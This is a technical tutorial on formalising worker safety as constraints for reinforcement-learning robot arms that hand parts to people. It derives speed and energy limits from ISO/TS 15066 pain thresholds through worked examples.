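# Formalising human safety and stability as constraints for reinforcement learning in shared human-robot tasks

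## The task, the learner and the person

Industrial robots have traditionally worked inside cages or other enclosures, away from people. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have also sold collaborative robot arms, or cobots, which have light links, rounded edges and more sensors. They are meant for open workplaces where a person may bump into the machine or touch it on purpose. Engineers can program such an arm by hand or use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns the robot's behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. With reinforcement learning, the engineer needs no equations for how the arm, the object and the person will move, but an error during the trials can injure a person nearby.

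Formalising human safety means restating "do not hurt the worker" as conditions on quantities that a robot can measure and control, such as distance, speed, force and energy. Such a condition is a constraint if the robot must meet it no matter how much reward it would gain by breaking it.

### Forms of shared task

In a shared task, a robot and a person work in the same space at the same time, with or without intended contact. Roboticists classify these tasks by how closely the two partners depend on each other, but they define the classes differently. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) uses three classes: co-existence (robots move goods through a warehouse while people pack), co-operation (person and robot handle the same item one after the other) and collaboration, which covers handing objects over and carrying them jointly. *Redefining End-of-Life*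 (2026), on the remanufacturing of electronics, uses four levels and counts taking turns on one workpiece as collaboration. Because the labels vary, it is clearer to say that robot and person work side by side without contact, take turns, hand something over, or carry something together.

The most important factor for safety is whether the task can succeed without physical contact. Side-by-side work can, and so can turn-taking if the robot withdraws before the person reaches in. When a person and a robot carry a board together, they exert forces on each other through it for as long as both hold it. A handover is briefer, but it brings the person's hand and the robot's gripper to the same spot while both are moving.

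Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020), in *Object Handovers*, define a handover as a joint action in which a giver transfers an object to a receiver. In the pre-handover phase, the two signal to each other and the giver grasps and carries the object. The receiver may also move a hand towards where they expect the object to arrive, so the hand can be in a robot giver's path before the robot has finished its approach. The physical exchange starts when the receiver first touches the object and ends when the giver has let go completely. The review also distinguishes direct, hand-to-hand handovers from indirect ones, in which the giver puts the object down on a surface. An indirect handover lets the receiver choose when and how to pick the object up, and would also remove most opportunities for the gripper and hand to touch. Direct handovers can save the receiver some movement, and almost all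 the robotics work in the review is on them.

The example here is a workstation where a robot arm hands parts directly to a worker across a table. The arm has seven joints and is in the same class as the Franka Panda, a light manipulator common in research laboratories. It takes a part from a tray, carries it over the table and holds it out. The gripper opens once the worker has hold of the part. Between handovers, the worker's forearms rest near the table edge. When the worker leans in to look at something, their face comes within the arm's reach.

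A wrist in mid-air can move away when the gripper hits it, but a forearm resting on the table edge may be trapped in a clamped contact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) show in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that clamped contact is worse because the limb cannot move away, so nearly all the energy transferred from the robot to the person compresses tissue. Contact with the face is a third case, with its own types of injury.

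Laboratories have built workstations similar to this one. In *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a Franka Research 3, also a seven-joint arm, hands a stationery organiser to a seated person who needs a pen.

### How the robot learns

At each step the learning algorithm receives a state, a list of numbers that describes the situation: the arm's joint angles and speeds, the position of the part, the position of the worker's hand. It chooses an action, for instance to move the gripper two centimetres to the left. A new state follows, and with it a reward, a single number that scores the step. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to its next action; today it is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, here one handover, and it ends when the worker has the part or the time runs out.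 The formal name for this arrangement of states, actions, transitions and rewards is a Markov decision process, and the algorithm searches for the policy π that maximises

$$
J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^{k}\, r(s_k, a_k)\right],
$$

where $s_k$ and $a_k$ are the state and action at step $k$, $K$ is the last step, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that varies by chance, the worker's movements included. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 50 counts for about 61% of its face value and one at step 150 for about 22%. A preference for speed is therefore present even when nobody has written a term for time.

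The designer decides what goes into the reward. In Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023), in *Human-Robot Gym*|

In one benchmark of simulated shared tasks, some rewards are sparse, given only for success, while others are dense and grow as the gripper nears its goal. In the handover tasks, the reward is also delayed, because a real person needs a moment to approve the exchange.

The designer also decides what goes into the state. Thumm and colleagues found that training went better when the observation included only the positions of the person's hands instead of the whole body. At the workstation, however, a policy that receives only hand positions cannot respond to a face that comes close, so another part of the system has to monitor the face.

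To find good actions, the algorithm must explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, point out that a model-free learner, which builds no model of how the world responds, cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. Such trials could injure a worker, so exploration usually happens in simulation.

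During training, the algorithm changes the policy that the robot will run in deployment. *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation* (2025) describes a planner trained on data collected in a simulator and then tested on a physical Panda robot, with a stereo camera to locate the person's arms. Some systems keep learning during operation, so the person working with the robot is also present while it explores.

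### A fast handover and a struck wrist

Suppose the designer of the workstation gives the algorithm 10 points for a completed handover and subtracts 1 point per second. One policy drives the part straight to the worker in three seconds and hits the wrist hard in one handover out of fifty. Another slows down near the hand and takes five seconds. If we ignore discounting, the fast policy earns 7 points and the careful one 5, so training favours the fast one. The fast policy would earn the same 7 points if the gripper hit the wrist every time, provided the worker still took the part, because the reward has no term for hitting the wrist.

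*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in simulation. Its task runs in the opposite direction, with a robot arm picking a small object from a person's open palm, so some contact is unavoidable. The state has nine numbers (the positions of the gripper and hand, and the gripper's velocity), the action is a small displacement of the gripper, and an episode lasts at most 150 steps. When rewarded only for reaching the hand, the policy collected the highest total reward of all the variants but pressed on the hand with more than 50 newtons, the study's limit, in 52% of attempts. Adding a term for contact force to the reward reduced that to 13%, and further terms for jerky motion and for step size near the hand reduced it to 0.2%.

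A better reward therefore helps a great deal, but it only penalises harm and does not rule it out. At a thousand handovers a day, a 0.2% rate of excessive contact means two such contacts daily. The result also depends on the weights, which Mulkana and colleagues chose by comparing variants; doubling the weight on force alone made the robot overcautious. The simulated hand was a half-kilogram flat plate that was free to move, so it poorly represents a hand braced against a table. In 360 trials on a real robot with 12 participants, the measured forces stayed below 10 newtons, but by then the researchers had added a safety filter, a layer between policy and robot that alters unsafe actions, so the low forces cannot be attributed to the reward alone. A constrained Markov decision process at least separates harm from reward, by treating harm as a cost whose accumulated total must stay under a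 set limit.

### Two protective methods, and what counts as collaborative

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. The method needs a reliable measurement of the person's position and an assumption about how fast the person can move.

Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps the force, pressure or energy of that contact below limits set for each body region. Applying it requires knowing which part of the body the robot might hit and whether that part can recoil.

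Thumm and colleagues assign speed and separation monitoring to reaching, picking and placing, and collaborative lifting. They assign power and force limiting to both handover tasks, because a robot that always stops before contact is too restricted to hand anything over. The workstation can use speed and separation monitoring while the arm crosses the table, and power and force limiting around the exchange.

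Numerical limits for contact come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In February 2025, ISO published a revised ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications and robot cells. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision brings the requirements for collaborative work into the main standard. Zanella and colleagues explain that, under the revision, an integrator (the firm that assembles the robot, tools and workplace into a working system) can design, verify and validate an application as collaborative, but no longer a robot by itself. They see a concrete risk that people who believe a collaborative robot's design makes it safe will neglect other controls.

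At the workstation, the same arm at the same speed is a greater hazard when it carries a bracket with a sharp corner than when it carries a foam block, because the corner concentrates the force on a small patch of skin. Moving the table edge changes whether a forearm can recoil. A retrained policy moves the arm along new paths, so it seems right to treat retraining as a change to the application as well. The standard excludes medical uses, consumer products and service robots to which the public has access, according to ISO's page for the document (ISO, 2025), so it does not cover a household robot that hands over cutlery.

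### Safety, stability and convergence

Safety means that the robot does not harm the person, and control theorists treat it as satisfying constraints over time. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that meeting a constraint now does not guarantee meeting it later. For example, a robot arm moving fast a few centimetres from a person's wrist has not touched anyone, but it may already be unable to brake in time.

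A motion is stable if it stays bounded, or returns to its target, after a disturbance. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, describe stability in terms of a target state. Trajectories that start near the target must remain near it or converge to it. Once the worker grips the part, the arm, the part and the worker's hand form one moving system, and their coupled motion has to stay bounded.

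A stable robot can be unsafe. If the controller's target lies just below the worker's forearm, the robot arm may settle smoothly and hold the forearm against the table edge with a steady force that injures it. A robot arm can also become unstable and begin to oscillate in the worker's grip while every force is still too small to hurt.

Machine-learning researchers use "stability" in a different sense, to mean that the learning algorithm settles on a policy instead of swinging between good and bad ones. Mulkana and colleagues use it this way when they credit their training algorithm with promoting "exploration and stability". Convergence is useful in training, but it doesn't make the robot safe, because an algorithm can converge on the policy that hits the wrist. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning for the running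 system as "none intrinsic". Here, "stability" on its own refers to the motion of the robot and the person.

### The steps of formalisation

For the workstation, the work of turning "do not hurt the worker" into conditions on the robot runs in this order:

1. Choose the harm to prevent, such as a bruised wrist or a crushed forearm, and a measurable quantity that stands for it.
2. Compute a limit on that quantity, and from it a limit on the arm's speed or energy.
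3. Model the person: how fast a hand or head can move, and where it could be by the time the arm has stopped.
4. State a stability condition for the arm while the worker holds the part.
5. Write the limits into the learning problem, apart from the reward.
6. Enforce them on every action, with a layer between the policy and the robot.
7. Train the policy under the limits it will later run under.
8. Test on the real robot whether the conditions hold, and whether the worker moves as step 3 assumed.

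## Deciding which harms to prevent and what to measure

"Do not hurt the worker" leaves open what counts as hurt. A bruise clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a painful knock that leaves no mark counts, or a robot arm that frightens the worker without touching them. Each answer calls for measuring a different quantity, and the evidence on where to set the limit is much better for some quantities than for others.

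### Injury, pain, discomfort and perceived safety

Injury is damage to tissue, such as a bruise, a cut or a broken finger. Many of the older thresholds come from car-crash research, which often expressed them as energy. For the skull, researchers loaded bone until it broke and took the area under the stress-strain curve as the energy needed to break it. Zanella and colleagues point out that injury thresholds vary less between people than pain thresholds because they do not rely on self-report. However, the data come mainly from post-mortem specimens, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, so there is little on mild injuries, the kind a light robot arm is most likely to cause. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) fills part of this gap by using pig tissue to set thresholds for the hand and finger, including for contacts that shear the skin.

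Researchers can measure pain in living volunteers, typically by pressing a probe against the skin until the person reports that it hurts. One such study, at the University of Mainz, tested 100 healthy adults at 29 body regions and is a main source for the limits in ISO/TS 15066. However, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls most of those limits preliminary and reports its own tests of impact and pinching on 112 people. Other studies used narrow samples. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 men at 15 sites on the body. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 men at 29 sites and distinguished the onset of pain from the most a person will bear.

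*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people, found results considerably different from those of earlier studies and attributes the differences to different contact conditions. Its comparison uses the 75th percentile of the force at which pain began. If a designer adopted that value as a limit, about three quarters of people like those in the trial would feel pain at or below it. A "pain threshold" in a table therefore reflects a choice about how many people may feel pain, and the designer should know what that choice was.

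Designers use pain limits to prevent injury because they assume that pain starts before damage does. This assumption is reasonable for blunt contact, but it can fail when a limit set for blunt contact is applied to sharp contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) cites tests on tissue samples in which the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage from sharp or edged objects in clamped contact.

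Discomfort covers contact or posture that is unpleasant but not painful, such as when a gripper makes the worker reach too far. There appears to be no table of discomfort thresholds comparable to those for pain.

Perceived safety is a person's own sense of risk. In his lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, Linard distinguishes it from objective safety, the record of what actually went wrong, and normative safety, compliance with standards and good practice. Researchers measure perceived safety with questionnaires, reaction times and the distance people keep from a robot. That distance changes with the robot's appearance, the task and whether the robot is physically present, and people's answers do not always match their behaviour. A single threshold for perceived safety is therefore unlikely. Perceived safety can also be higher or lower than objective safety.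 A worker who trusts a robot arm too much may lean in with their face close to the gripper, so a high questionnaire score is not evidence that the workstation is safe.

### Comparing the quantities

The distance between the robot arm and the worker is a single measurement that covers every contact harm, since an arm that stays away cannot bruise or cut anyone. A camera or laser scanner can measure it before contact, with some error and delay. However, the robot controls only its own movement, so the worker can still reduce the distance, and a direct handover requires the two to come close. Once the worker touches the part, the distance is too small to show whether the handover is gentle or is crushing a finger.

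When the same two bodies collide, a higher relative speed makes the impact more severe. Joint sensors measure the arm's speed, but the controller has to estimate the worker's speed and can change only the arm's. Speed also doesn't account for mass or shape. A final draft of the revised ISO 10218-2 includes a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 metres per second counts as safe. Thumm and colleagues object that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits at that speed, and that even a light one can injure someone with a sharp edge. Speed is also a poor measure of the danger from slow crushing, because an arm pinning a worker's forearm to the table may be pressing hard while hardly moving.

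Contact force covers crushing, and the standard sets limits on it for each body region. Before contact, the robot can only predict the force from assumptions about mass and tissue stiffness. After contact, it can measure the force or infer it from motor currents, but Thumm and colleagues cite tests in which robots reacted too slowly to reduce the first peak by much. Force feedback is more useful in the sustained phase that follows. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) recommends limits on the size of the force, how fast it rises, and its impulse (force added up over time), to catch both sharp peaks and long pushes.

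Pressure, which is force divided by contact area, reflects the load on the skin more closely than force alone, but contact area is hard to measure. A force sensor at the robot's wrist measures the total force, not whether a flat face or a corner of the part is transmitting it. The robot can reduce pressure by turning a blunt side of the part towards the person, but this requires information about the part's shape and where contact will occur.

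Kinetic energy is half the effective mass times the square of the speed. Unlike force and pressure, it can be computed before contact, from the joint speeds and a model of the arm's mass, and the controller can lower it by slowing the arm. It is a good measure for blunt impacts, but it doesn't capture steady pressing or the area of contact. Zanella and colleagues illustrate the effect of area with a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy. The needle concentrates the load at more than 1,000 newtons per square centimetre and causes sharp pain, while the foam ball spreads it at less than 50 and causes a dull pain or none. Contacts with equal energy can feel different because energy is force added up over the distance that the tissue gives way, whereas the nerves that signal pain respond to how fast and how unevenly the tissue deforms.

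An energy limit can still work if it depends on shape. Thumm and colleagues list the following limits for the hand, in joules:

| Shape that touches the hand | Hand clamped | Hand free to recoil |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Edge | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 |

For a clamped hand, the energy limit for an edge is about one twenty-fifth of the limit for a blunt surface. For a free hand, however, the limit for a wedge is four times the limit for a blunt surface, probably because the two limits are meant to prevent different harms. The blunt values come from the ISO standard, which bases its limits on pain. The wedge value comes from *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), a study of skin injury that used substitute tissue. A wedge striking a worker at 1.5 joules might cause considerable pain without breaking the skin.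 It helps to check which harm each entry refers to before copying such a table into a constraint.

Power, the rate at which energy flows, matters because a robot within its energy limit can still release that energy suddenly and jerk the worker's hand. Researchers have proposed a measure called Head Impact Power, which relates the power of a head impact to the probability of concussion, but it has no threshold for the wrist. The robot can use joint torques and speeds to estimate the power its controller supplies, and add damping to limit it. When the robot holds the worker's forearm in a steady clamp, nothing moves, so the kinetic energy and the power delivered to the forearm are both zero however hard the robot presses. The workstation therefore needs a force limit as well.

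### What the robot carries

The part a robot holds can be a hazard, as well as the arm itself. Most collaborative arms have blunt links, so Thumm and colleagues assign a contact shape to each link and let the last one depend on the gripper and tool. A part in the gripper can change that shape with every handover, so the energy limit has to change when the arm puts down a foam block and picks up a bracket.

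Direction also matters with a blade. A knife the robot offers handle first is a different hazard from one it offers point first, even at the same speed and energy. The robot can control the orientation and compute it in advance if it has recognised the knife and determined how the knife sits in the gripper.

None of the six quantities is enough when the robot is handling a hot drink. The robot can scald someone without touching them, by tilting the cup or stopping too abruptly above their lap. Preventing this requires measuring the liquid's temperature, the cup's tilt and acceleration, and whether a person is underneath. The arm can measure its own tilt and acceleration precisely, but needs a separate sensor for temperature. Mechanical limits may conflict with preventing scalds, since an emergency stop that protects the worker from the arm can throw the drink forward.

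Simulations have started to include such effects for objects. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot and each simulated object a health score, which is reduced by mechanical loads, extreme temperatures and liquids. A laptop loses health when water reaches it, and a toy loses health above a set temperature. The damage model covers property and the robot but not people, so a policy trained to keep these scores high could protect the laptop from the coffee without having learnt anything about the person beside it.

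### Cases that test the definitions

A robot that is switched off and touches nobody meets every limit discussed above. Zanella and colleagues use this case to argue that safety limits make sense only together with a task. The formal problem for the workstation therefore needs a reward for handovers, or a minimum number per hour. Otherwise the best way to satisfy the constraints is to do nothing. Switching the robot off also doesn't always remove the harm. If the brakes lock while the gripper has a forearm pinned, the arm's speed and energy drop to zero but the forearm stays trapped.

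A worker who runs into a stationary robot arm may be hurt even though the arm satisfies the constraint set by Thumm and colleagues. They require that either no contact is possible or the kinetic energy of the robot link stays below the threshold for the body part, and a stationary arm has no kinetic energy. They allow for body parts moving at up to 1.6 metres per second. ISO/TS 15066 gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms, so at that speed it carries about 2.6 joules, twice the 1.3 joules that Thumm and colleagues permit for blunt contact with the lower arm. If the braked arm does not give way, most of that energy goes into tissue.

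A condition based on relative speed would count the collision as a violation, even though no action by the robot could have prevented it. A learning algorithm trained with that condition may learn to keep the arm folded away. It seems better to constrain what the robot contributes and to deal with the rest through padding and the layout of the workplace, although people can then be hurt even when the constraint holds.

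Repeated loading is harder. Suppose the gripper opens only after the worker has pulled on the part with 20 newtons for one second, and that the worker takes a thousand parts in a shift. No single pull comes near a pain limit, but the shoulder has to do all of them. A natural answer is to add up the load, and the details of the sum matter. In their simulator, Balaji and colleagues compute the mechanical damage at each moment as

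$$
d(t) = \Lambda \max\big(\varepsilon(t) - \varepsilon_0,\; 0\big),
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the load, $\varepsilon_0$ is a threshold and Λ sets how fast damage grows above it. This is sensible for a wine bottle, which survives any number of gentle touches. Applied to the shoulder with a threshold of 50 newtons, it gives a thousand pulls at 20 newtons a total of zero. Without the threshold, the total is 20,000 newton-seconds, and then the designer has no accepted figure to compare it with. The period of the sum matters too. If the cost restarts with each handover, the learning algorithm never sees a shift's worth of strain.

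Current standards offer little help with sustained contact. Zanella and colleagues describe ISO/TS 15066 as distinguishing only transient from quasi-static contact, with the boundary at half a second. Under that scheme, a one-second push and a ten-minute push fall under the same limit, and repeated pushes are treated as separate events. The Mainz experiments measured the load at which slow pressing starts to hurt, not how long a person can tolerate a lighter load.

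### Requirements nobody can write down in advance

All of this assumes that the designer can list the harms. Low and Kumar (2025) argue in *TRACES* that this is often impossible in practice, because the designer would have to anticipate every unsafe behaviour. One alternative is to let people interrupt the robot and to infer the constraint from when they do.

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model a supervisor who watches a learner and stops it when danger seems near. The probability of a stop in state $s$ under policy π is

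$$
P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\left(-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} c(s_t, a_t)\right]\right),
$$

where the sum starts from $s$ and $c$ is the unknown danger of each state and action. Larger values of α and γ describe a more cautious supervisor. If the only danger ahead is a hazard of cost 1 in ten steps' time, and α is 1, the chance of a stop now is about 10% for γ = 0.8 and about 52% for γ = 0.97. The learner runs this reasoning backwards. From a record of where it was stopped and where it was not, it estimates $c$ by Bayesian inference.

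They tested the method on a simulated point that moves on a plane towards a goal, with five fixed hazards. After 100 interactions with a simulated supervisor, who gave ten pieces of feedback each time, the learner collected about five times as much reward as the best of three agents trained only to reach the goal. To check the model of the supervisor, they asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos and mark when, if at all, they would intervene. The model could match the typical human stopping time for some value of γ in only three of the four episodes plotted.

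A constraint inferred this way may not cover a hazard that no supervisor has seen. It also depends on the supervisor's attention, because the method counts any run without a stop as evidence of safety, even if the supervisor was looking away. Poletti and colleagues subtract the estimated danger from the reward, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the danger. At the workstation, the impact phase of a collision lasts less than half a second, which is probably too short for a worker to signal a stop. Stop signals are better suited to slower problems that people can see coming, such as an arm that crowds the worker or holds the part too high.

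Another approach is to derive the limits from what an object is, as *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does for a Franka Research 3 arm. The system uses camera images to map the scene and label its objects, then gives a language model (GPT-4o) the names of the held object and each nearby object. The model returns which positions to avoid, which objects to approach slowly and whether the gripper may rotate. For example, the arm may not carry a cup of water over a laptop, but it may carry a dry sponge anywhere that is free of collisions. A safety filter then alters commands that would break these rules.

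Judged against more than 50 constraints written by people, the language model identified 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. Its errors were mostly unnecessary restrictions, which slow the arm without making it less safe. Tests with a person steering the arm compared the full filter with one that only prevented collisions, using 40 trajectories per method. When the arm carried a knife among balloons and paper towels, it violated at least one constraint in 49% of time steps without a filter, 31% with the collision filter and none with the full filter.

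The zero result shows only that the filter enforced the rules it received, not that those rules, which the language model wrote, were right. The rule against tilting a cup was a penalty in the filter's objective rather than a hard limit, so the hot drink had weaker protection than the laptop. The scenes were static, and the rules concerned objects. To protect a worker's hand from the knife, the system would have to update its map as fast as the hand moves.

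### The list for the workstation

These choices give the list below for the arm that hands parts across the table. The energy limits come from Thumm and colleagues, and the other quantities still need numerical values.

| Harm | Quantity | Sensor | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruised hand or wrist in mid-air | Kinetic energy at the contact point, up to 0.49 J for a blunt surface | Joint sensors with a mass model; camera for the hand | The worker's own speed; pain from shapes whose limit covers only skin injury |
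| Forearm crushed against the table edge | Kinetic energy before contact, up to 1.3 J if blunt; contact force afterwards | Joint sensors and camera; joint torque or wrist force sensor | How long the arm presses; a forearm still pinned after a stop |
| Blow to the face | Distance to the head; kinetic energy up to 0.11 J if blunt as a fallback | Camera that tracks the head | A head hidden from the camera; a worker who leans in suddenly |
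| Cut from a sharp part | Shape and orientation of the part; kinetic energy up to 0.02 J for an edge against a clamped hand | Part number from the tray; camera | A part in the wrong slot; an unexpected burr |
| Burn from a hot part | Surface temperature and time in the hand | Infrared sensor | A part hotter inside than at its surface |
| Strained shoulder | Pulling force added up over the shift | Wrist force sensor with a log | No accepted limit; strain from work elsewhere |
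| Fear, or too much trust | Distance the worker keeps; questionnaire answers | Camera; survey | No general threshold; answers that do not match behaviour |

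## Turning pain thresholds into limits on speed and energy

The energy limits in the list above are based on a short calculation in ISO/TS 15066, which converts the largest force that a part of the body should have to bear into the highest speed at which the robot arm may touch it. The result depends heavily on the inputs. For one robot arm and one forearm, the limit is 1.32 metres per second if the forearm can recoil and 0.34 if the table edge holds it in place.

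### Two masses and a spring

The model treats the robot arm as a single mass $m_R$, the struck body part as a mass $m_H$, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness $k$, the force needed per unit of compression. Both masses are effective masses, which can differ considerably from what a scale would show. In an example from Zanella and colleagues, the forearm of an average man weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but the standard sets its effective mass at 2 kilograms because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For the thigh, the standard uses 75 kilograms, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull the leg back.

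Suppose the arm arrives at speed $v$ while the body part is at rest. (If the person is moving, $v$ is the relative speed.) The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed $v_*$. Total momentum stays the same, so

$$
m_R v = (m_R + m_H)\, v_*, \qquad v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\, v .
$$

At that moment the two masses have less kinetic energy than the arm brought with it. The difference has gone into compressing the tissue:

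$$
\tfrac12 m_R v^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R + m_H)\, v_*^2 = \tfrac12 \mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.
$$

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A linear spring under a force $F$ stores the energy $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force, and from it the permitted speed:

$$
F = v\sqrt{k\mu}, \qquad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\mu}} .
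$$

The same limit can be written in terms of the energy that the tissue may store, $U_{\max} = F_{\max}^2/2k$, as $v_{\max} = \sqrt{2U_{\max}/\mu}$. Zanella and colleagues mistakenly omit the factor of 2 from this formula for $v_{\max}$, so code for the limit should use the version given here.

A clamped body part cannot move, so the model treats it as infinitely heavy. Then μ equals $m_R$, and all the arm's kinetic energy goes into the tissue.

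According to *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023), the standard assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not spring apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the limit holds without this assumption, because the force peaks at maximum compression, before any rebound.

For the forearm, the model predicts the peak about 10 milliseconds after first touch. In the pendulum tests of *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, the peak came after 29 to 41 milliseconds on average, depending on the body part and the shape of the impactor. In both cases the robot has very little time to react, so it has to be slow enough before contact.

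### Where the force limits come from

ISO/TS 15066 lists a maximum force and pressure for each body region, and Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 adopted these limits unchanged. For slow, sustained pressing, the force limit is 160 newtons on the forearm and 65 on the face.

Behrens and colleagues trace only the pressure limits in the table to the Mainz experiments, which used slow pressing on 100 adults. They describe the force limits, which apply to blunt surfaces, as estimates from older literature, to be used until better data are available. The speed formula uses these force limits, so it depends on the less well-supported values in the table.

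Pain thresholds from slow pressing are also a poor guide to impacts. The standard allows twice the pressing limit for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the face and skull, on the evidence that tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one. Behrens and colleagues tested pressing and impact at the same body sites, mostly on different groups of volunteers, and found that the force at which pain began was on average 1.8 times as high for impacts, with the ratio ranging from 1.1 to 2.7 across sites. Doubling the limit is therefore reasonable on average but too generous for some parts of the body.

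### The forearm and the face in numbers

The standard takes the effective mass of a robot to be half its moving mass plus whatever it carries. For a Franka Panda without gripper or load, that makes 5.545 kilograms. The forearm has an effective mass of 2 kilograms and a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre, so μ is 1.47 kilograms. If the forearm can recoil, the impact limit of 320 newtons applies:

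$$
v_{\max} = \frac{320}{\sqrt{40\,000 \times 1.47}} \approx 1.32 \text{ m/s}.
$$

If the forearm is trapped against the table edge, the limit falls to 160 newtons and the full 5.545 kilograms count:

$$
v_{\max} = \frac{160}{\sqrt{40\,000 \times 5.545}} \approx 0.34 \text{ m/s}.
$$

The lower force limit halves the speed, and the loss of recoil nearly halves it again.

The same steps give limits for the other body parts that matter at the workstation. The hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) lists the hand's force limits as 280 newtons in the first half-second and 140 newtons after that. The face has the same stiffness as the hand and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms.

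| Contact | Force limit | Permitted speed | Energy stored in the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm, free to recoil | 320 N | 1.32 m/s | 1.28 J |
| Forearm, clamped | 160 N | 0.34 m/s | 0.32 J |
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 1.39 m/s | 0.52 J |
| Hand, clamped | 140 N | 0.22 m/s | 0.13 J |
| Face, free to recoil | 65 N | 0.15 m/s | 0.03 J |
| Face, clamped | 65 N | 0.10 m/s | 0.03 J |

For the forearm and the face, these speeds agree with the tables in Zanella and colleagues. Their speeds for the hand are about 40% higher than these inputs allow, so the lower values seem safer. The forehead's limit is slightly higher than the face's, at 0.21 metres per second if the head can recoil. This uses the force of 130 newtons, stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre and mass of 4.4 kilograms listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*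 (2023).

Two energy limits in the workstation list now look too high. The 1.3 joules for a forearm at the table edge corresponds to the doubled force of 320 newtons, but 160 newtons allows only 0.32 joules. The 0.11 joules for the face corresponds to 130 newtons, but the standard does not permit a higher force for brief contact with the face. At 65 newtons, the limit for the face is about 0.03 joules, and an arm that used the higher figure could strike it at twice the permitted speed.

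An energy limit must also specify whether it applies to the arm's kinetic energy or to the energy transferred to the person's tissue. At 1.32 metres per second, the arm has 4.8 joules of kinetic energy, but only 1.28 joules go into the tissue of a forearm that is free to move. Zanella and colleagues point out that some controllers keep the arm's whole kinetic energy below the tissue limit, which amounts to assuming that the body part is clamped in every contact. Thumm and colleagues set their constraint this way. For a free forearm and a limit of 1.28 joules, that rule permits about 0.68 metres per second instead of 1.32.

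The energy that the tissue doesn't absorb can still do harm. When the compression is greatest, the forearm and the robot arm are moving together at nearly 1 metre per second. If a shelf or machine frame is a few centimetres behind the forearm, a free contact can turn into a clamped one before the robot arm has stopped.

### When the body part cannot recoil

Zanella and colleagues argue that the standard may understate the risk to trapped body parts. In their reading, it lowers the force limit for clamped contact but still calculates the permitted speed as if the body part could recoil. For the forearm, a force limit of 160 newtons and a reduced mass of 1.47 kilograms give a permitted speed of 0.66 metres per second. If the forearm is trapped, the model predicts a peak force of about 311 newtons at that speed, almost twice the limit. The gap is widest for the neck, hands and arms, because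 they are light and recoil reduces the force on them most. This finding is calculated from the spring model, without collision tests.

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, read the specification differently and find no formula for clamped contact, only the option to measure. They also find two conflicting definitions of quasi-static contact. One depends on whether the body part can recoil, while the other also requires the force to last for an extended time. If a robot arm hits a trapped forearm and backs off after a fifth of a second, the contact is quasi-static under the first definition but not the second. Guidance from the certification company TÜV Austria treats a contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can withdraw afterwards. At the workstation, the choice between these readings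 determines whether a brief knock against the table edge may reach 160 or 320 newtons, and so whether the arm may move at 0.34 or 0.68 metres per second.

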